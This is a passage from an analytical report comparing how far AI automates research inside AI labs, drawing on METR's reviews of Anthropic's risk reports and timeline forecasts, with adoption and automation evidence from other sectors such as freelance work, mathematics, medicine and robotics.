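She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff voted with emoji, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial showed that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up at all.

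Kwa's 2.5 is also far below Cotra's 10. Part of the gap may be real, since Kwa used second-quarter data and counted only help with code, and better models had arrived by October. Some of it comes from Cotra's assumption that AI caused the whole doubling. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, researchers would need to be only 3.7 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula. That formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is why Cotra chose a higher number.

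Whichever figure is right, it can't show that AI research is further along in automation than other work. METR studied one company in one sector, and ranking sectors would require similar measurements from law firms, hospitals and ordinary software companies. The assessment also doesn't test the effect of cheap compute, because Anthropic might have run just as many agents at list price.

### Anthropic's August risk report

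METR's second task at Anthropic was to review what the company said about automated research in its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). Brinsa describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

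METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording matters because Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling as a warning sign. Cotra summarises the threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

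In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra believes that Anthropic has now crossed it. In its prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

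Outside reviewers had less evidence earlier in the year. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and accepted that the risk was very low, but did not think the company's evidence showed this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument covered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before then.

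### The judgement that is still missing

Full automation would require AI to choose good research as well as carry it out. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In Epoch AI's ratings from June 2026, as Globaia summarises them, AI already leads on writing code, generating training data and launching runs, but when people choose what to work on or divide up the compute, it only helps them think.

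PostTrainBench, a public benchmark, shows a similar gap on a better-defined problem. Each agent gets a small open model and has to train it to score better on a set of tests. Import AI reports that models trained by the best agents in April 2026 scored 25% to 28%, while versions of the same models trained by the labs' own staff scored 51%. This is a demanding comparison, because experienced teams prepared the staff-trained versions for public release.

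Jack Clark of Anthropic doubts that this kind of gap will last, because he thinks AI research needs few brilliant ideas. Researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI has not yet had an idea like that, but Clark expects it could advance the field without one, only more slowly.

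### Forecasts of full automation

In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that a frontier model could train its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He put the chance at only 30% for 2027 because he thinks the work still needs some creativity. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI lacks something that people will have to invent.

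METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect automation sooner. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, it would lead to superintelligence within a year, by autumn 2027. She calls this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes no bottleneck gets in the way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and may have missed some.

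The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts more than anyone else. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, barely changed them. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The update defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI.

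They began with METR's doubling and its guess of 80%, and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to work out when a superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
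| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic publishes | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The last three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The last one also relies on staff reports, which could make its date too early. The four methods' dates are not fully independent, because they draw heavily on data from one company.

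The earliest date deserves the most caution. Before November, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by now. Keeping only the runs that agree with METR means relying on unusual runs of a model that has just proved badly wrong. The forecasters have not settled why it was wrong and call their analysis highly preliminary.

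Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the forecasters may be overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Three writers at the publication Scheme, whose argument Globaia summarises, make a more sceptical forecast. They think a single bigger training run could have produced the jump in Anthropic's scores. In that case, AI may be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5, and they would expect superintelligence around 2030. METR's finding about training compute counts against their explanation, although nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the data. Their range fits Kwa's analysis, in which researchers who are 2.5 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.4.

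Scores over the next year should help settle the disagreement. Globaia reports that 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, while the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years if each gain speeds up the next. Anthropic's index rose 15 points a year at the old rate, so that would mean about 30 points in the first case and 60 to 75 in the second. The benchmarks may be too easy to measure a rise that large, because Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of them.

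## How far automation has gone in other work

To tell whether AI research will be automated first, we need to compare figures from OpenAI and Anthropic with figures from other fields. Good comparisons are scarce because governments ask businesses whether they use AI but rarely how much of the work it does, and few companies outside the labs have a reason to grade their own tasks from AL0 to AL5.

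### What businesses tell surveyors

In the survey round ending on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies. It was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. By early October the national rate had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate is 40.7%.

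These figures can't be compared with older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and even among the largest firms only about 13% reported such use (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The bureau now asks about any business function, so firms that use AI only for office work count too.

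Using AI once in two weeks is far from automating work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that two-thirds of the businesses that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. A much larger share of these firms, 69%, used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected jobs or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

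Both surveys were done when AI led less than 1% of the research work at Anthropic. A lab answering the same questions that winter might also have said that AI mostly helped its staff, so the surveys can't show how large the gap between labs and other employers became over the following months.

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. These businesses are presumably further along with AI than the average business.

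Some of the same economists also studied Anthropic's own staff, which helps with the comparison between departments needed to test the price explanation. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. They also found that individual employees' output rose over time as they adopted new AI tools. By August, interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. The gains went well beyond research, as they should if cheap compute helps every department. But salespeople at other companies also have AI tools, and the economists did not measure them in the same way.

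### What people use models for

Anthropic (2026) reported in its June Economic Index that computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude's use but 4% of American jobs. If use elsewhere follows the same pattern, the average worker in these occupations uses Claude about ten times as much as the average worker in other occupations, since (30 ÷ 4) ÷ (70 ÷ 96) ≈ 10. This estimate is rough because the 30% figure covers users worldwide, some of whom are programming for fun. Still, nearly all of these people work outside AI labs and don't get compute at cost.

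Businesses were delegating work to AI in 2025. That September, Anthropic classified 77% of business use of its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on its Claude.ai website. The API lets a company's own software call the model. Anthropic's March report found that by February 2026, use of both had shifted slightly from automation towards collaboration. Coding was still the largest use of Claude.ai, at 35%, but The Decoder notes that it was moving to the API.

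Customers also use more compute on better-paid work. In the June data, a typical conversation about a task from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. There were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Automation is harder to assess in translation. Anthropic rates how many decisions Claude makes in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and translation gets one of the lowest scores because the original text largely determines the result. Claude could therefore translate a whole contract without help and still score low. Finding out how much professional translation AI does would require data from translation agencies, partly because 44% of the translation conversations were personal.

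The tool people use affects how much they delegate, even when the model is the same. People who wrote a blog post with Claude's chat or office tools typically went back and forth with it 13 times, while those who used the coding agent Claude Code typically wrote a single prompt. Firms that are slow to automate may therefore have the wrong tools or habits, which cheaper tokens wouldn't fix.

Many companies publish the share of customer support queries that their chatbots resolve, but these figures may not be comparable, because only some companies may count a query as resolved when the customer gives up.

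### The freelance-project test

The Remote Labor Index is the best public test of whether AI can finish paid work without help. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built it at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. It works like this:

1. Freelancers supplied projects they had completed, including the client's brief, any input files, the finished work, and the time and price. After filtering, 240 projects remained. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.
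2. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work.
3. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a majority vote of three evaluators.

The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The researchers left out physical work, client-facing jobs such as customer service, and some work that is hard to evaluate on their platform, such as back-end programming. The test therefore covers little of the daily work of AI labs.

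In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. That figure covered 218 of the projects, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. With so few projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 21%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the score is probably out of date.

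Some of the improvement came from a better setup. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and take up to 24 hours. It worked on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. With a similar setup and a $50 budget, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

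These figures allow a rough check on whether the price of compute matters. If a client let the agent try every project and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, the client would save 15.8% of the average $633, or $100 a project, before paying for the agent. An attempt is therefore worth making if it costs less than $100. An attempt that used the full $150 would lose money at list price but save money for a lab paying half as much. The lab's discount could thus determine whether the agent is worth using, though most attempts may have cost less than the cap. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking the work and assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

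The researchers tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, but it accepted far too many projects from new models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people had accepted 8.3%. The labs' own figures may also be too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on AI to decide whether agents succeeded. If OpenAI's classifier overstated success by the same proportion, its 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks would fall to 16% to 20%, about the same as Fable 5's score on freelance projects. The true error is probably smaller, since OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and an AI judge can check code more easily than a 3D model of a ring.

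Agents' success rate on the freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose, although at OpenAI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Agents still cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish some jobs that take a professional a day in minutes.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own office work, including graphic design, writing short research articles and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, and the best two earned an average of 65% of the marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that even the newest models did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A client might reject all work that earns 65%, which helps explain why agents can score well on tests that give partial credit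 and still complete few whole projects.

### Mathematics, medicine and robots

AI may be closer to working alone in mathematics than in AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with answers a computer can check. The model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems. But mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and develop new theories, and nobody seems to have measured how much of that work AI does.

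Mathematics also doesn't test the price explanation cleanly, because AI labs produced many of these results with their own cheap compute. The labs didn't have many mathematicians on staff to replace, but problems with checkable answers are useful for training models, and a famous result is good publicity. Labs can evidently use their cheap compute in almost any field.

AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to find out whether a drug is safe. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use this example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by letting computer simulations replace some of it. Until testing gets faster, automating the chemists' work would leave much of the drug development timetable unchanged, as Amdahl's law predicts.

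Robots are improving quickly from a low base. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026 and then to 43% in the next three months. The two best systems are now general language models, not programs designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the machines are slow. Playground calculates that if the recent pace holds for a year, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark for about $12 each, though three months is a short basis for that forecast.

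### The sectors side by side

The table sorts the evidence by the three meanings of "first": the share of tasks that AI does, spending on AI per worker, and work done without people.

| Work | Share of tasks | Spending or use per worker | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research in labs | AI leads 26% at Anthropic | $2,400 a day at list price, OpenAI median | 46% of 2-to-4-hour tasks at OpenAI |
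| Commercial software | No comparable figure | About 10 times as much Claude use as other occupations | No comparable figure |
| Customer support | No comparable figure | No figure | Companies count resolved queries differently |
| Translation | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Mathematics | No figure | No figure | 98% of the hardest FrontierMath problems |
| Freelance digital projects | Not measured by task | Up to $150 a project | 15.8% of projects |
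| Drug development | No figure | No figure | Trials still need people |
| Robot tasks | No figure | No current figure | 43% of benchmark tasks, at least 80% of the time |

AI research has the only complete row in the table, mainly because labs measure themselves. It probably ranks first in spending per worker, since few other employers could justify spending $600,000 a year on tokens per employee. Its rank on the other two measures is uncertain. Ranking fields by the percentages in the last column would be meaningless, because those figures come from a mix of exam problems, freelance commissions and tasks chosen by researchers who know what their agents can do.

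The first two rows also overlap, because much of AI research is programming. As an invented example, suppose AI leads 40% of coding and 12% of everything else, both in labs and outside them. If lab researchers spend half their time on code, AI leads 26% of their work (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 12%). At a software company whose staff spend 80% of their time on code, it leads 34%. AI could therefore lead a larger share of the work at a software company than at Anthropic, even if it were no better at any particular task there.

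### Why some kinds of work lead

Automatic checking explains part of the pattern. Computers can check a mathematical answer and run tests on a program, and automation is well advanced in both mathematics and programming. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. When they tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

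But the successes in the first version of the freelance test were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval, and a computer can't reliably check most of those. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text tasks from many occupations. They found that AI was improving steadily across a broad range of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. They had picked tasks that a language model could attempt, which would make progress look more even than it is across the whole economy. A developer's priorities matter too. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a record mathematics score for Astra but ranks it behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, although computers can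 check much of the work in both.

Whether the work is already done on computers predicts adoption better. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* cites national survey data showing that information, professional services, education and finance lead by a wide margin, while agriculture, transport and construction lag. This can explain why AI research is ahead of construction, but not a lead over accountancy, where staff also work at computers all day.

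The effect of legal barriers depends on what counts as automation. Finance is one of the most strictly regulated industries and has one of the highest rates of AI use. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Regulation evidently doesn't stop these businesses from using AI, probably often for paperwork. Regulation matters much more when AI would work without a person. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. No law requires a licensed researcher to approve an experiment on a language model, which gives AI research a real advantage over medicine and law.

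Competition between labs is the hardest of these explanations to test, because no other industry is in the same race. If competition in general were enough, software companies should also be automating quickly, and limited evidence suggests that many are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms doing well commercially tend to use AI more widely, but their success could as easily be the cause of their AI use as the result. Competition also pushes labs to sell their tools, because a lab that kept its best coding agent to itself would lose customers to a rival that sold one. This makes it harder for the labs to keep a lead.

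People outside AI labs can now hire an agent for much less than a programmer. In Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), engineers who had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens estimated that Astra costs under $6 an hour as an AI engineer. The median American software developer earns about $66 an hour and a customer service representative about $21. If an hour of the agent's work is worth as much as an hour of a person's, the agent is cheaper for either job at list price.

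Intensive use costs more. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of tokens a day, and its agents run for about 46 hours per human workday (5.7 × 8), which suggests about $53 an hour at list price. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average. At $53 an hour, an agent would still be cheaper than a developer, but not cheaper than a customer service representative. A lab's discount might reduce the cost to between $8 and $31 an hour, so cheap compute could make agents cheaper than people for lower-paid work that needs a lot of tokens. This would apply to few customer queries, because most need far fewer tokens than a training experiment.

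### How far behind are outside software companies?

The most advanced software companies seem to be months behind the labs at most. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, began adding GPT-6 Astra to its product on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI gave some organisations access that day and planned to include all paying customers within days. OpenAI's researchers had been using Astra-class models since at least 7 August, and probably since July. On that evidence, they had a head start of four weeks to about two months.

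Latent.Space's engineers used Astra to choose and train models, label data and fix whole systems, tasks that make up much of AI research. They had access to the same ability as people inside a lab, but they got the model later. Labs may keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, in which case their lead is larger than it appears from public releases.

Outsiders can also avoid the lab's markup by using open-weight models, which some developers publish and anyone can run on rented chips for little more than the cost of the chips. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best of these models score about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If the gap in ordinary programming is similar, a software company can get compute nearly at cost by accepting a model about half a year behind the best closed ones.

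Typical businesses are much further behind. The share of American businesses that use AI at all rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, about 8 points a year, half of them would be using it in about three years. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so it could happen sooner. Businesses have been good at predicting their own adoption. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% of firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and adoption matched that expectation by the end of June.

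List prices for a given ability fall to the lab's current cost within about 4 to 14 months, so price can't be the main cause of a gap of years between a typical business and a lab. Software companies are also far ahead of the typical business, even though they pay the same list prices for the same models.

### Does most of AI's value lie outside research?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) argues that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity, and that much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment and from other improvements. They are responding to the common view that AI will change the economy mainly by doing research, which they attribute to the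 leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Three of the five main benefits that Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists in an essay on AI's future come from research, in biology, neuroscience and economics.

If they are right, labs have a strong reason to sell compute to the rest of the economy instead of using it for research. This resembles the market-size effect in induced-innovation theory.

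Critics reply that economic output is a poor measure of what research is worth, because a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to GDP. The usual defence is that Erdil and Barnett compare research with other activities and don't deny that new technology matters. Besides researchers, new technology needs factories, infrastructure and people to put it to use, so broad automation would speed up technological progress too.

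A better objection is that AI research could produce a model that both speeds up later research and replaces workers. An average over all past research includes work on paint and razors, which did neither. Suppose a model that can do most office work arrives two years early because AI research was automated. Economists would record most of the value in offices, even though automation in the labs brought it about sooner. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about where the value ends up even if AI research is the first work to be automated. The tests of open-ended work give some support to their other argument, that an AI able to replace researchers completely could also do most other jobs.

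Economists disagree about how much a burst of automated research would speed up growth. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Growth speeds up only slowly, with output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. This is because the tasks that people still do, called "weak links", hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to historical data, so it could greatly underestimate growth if AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that most economists who study AI leave out the possibility that it will improve itself, while most models of explosive growth leave out the practical limits on running an AI lab.

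Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they expect models to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. Early adoption figures for health care and finance suggest that simple uses spread much faster than that, though the decades-long lag may still apply to decisions AI makes without human supervision.

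On this explanation, AI labs would lead even if everyone paid the same for compute. Anthropic is a young company whose staff understand the models, and it has rebuilt its working methods around them. Older businesses have to change job descriptions, software and approval procedures that were not designed for agents. If organisation is the main obstacle, young companies outside the AI industry should also adopt AI sooner than old ones. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms and at more productive ones, none of which gets a lab's discount on compute.
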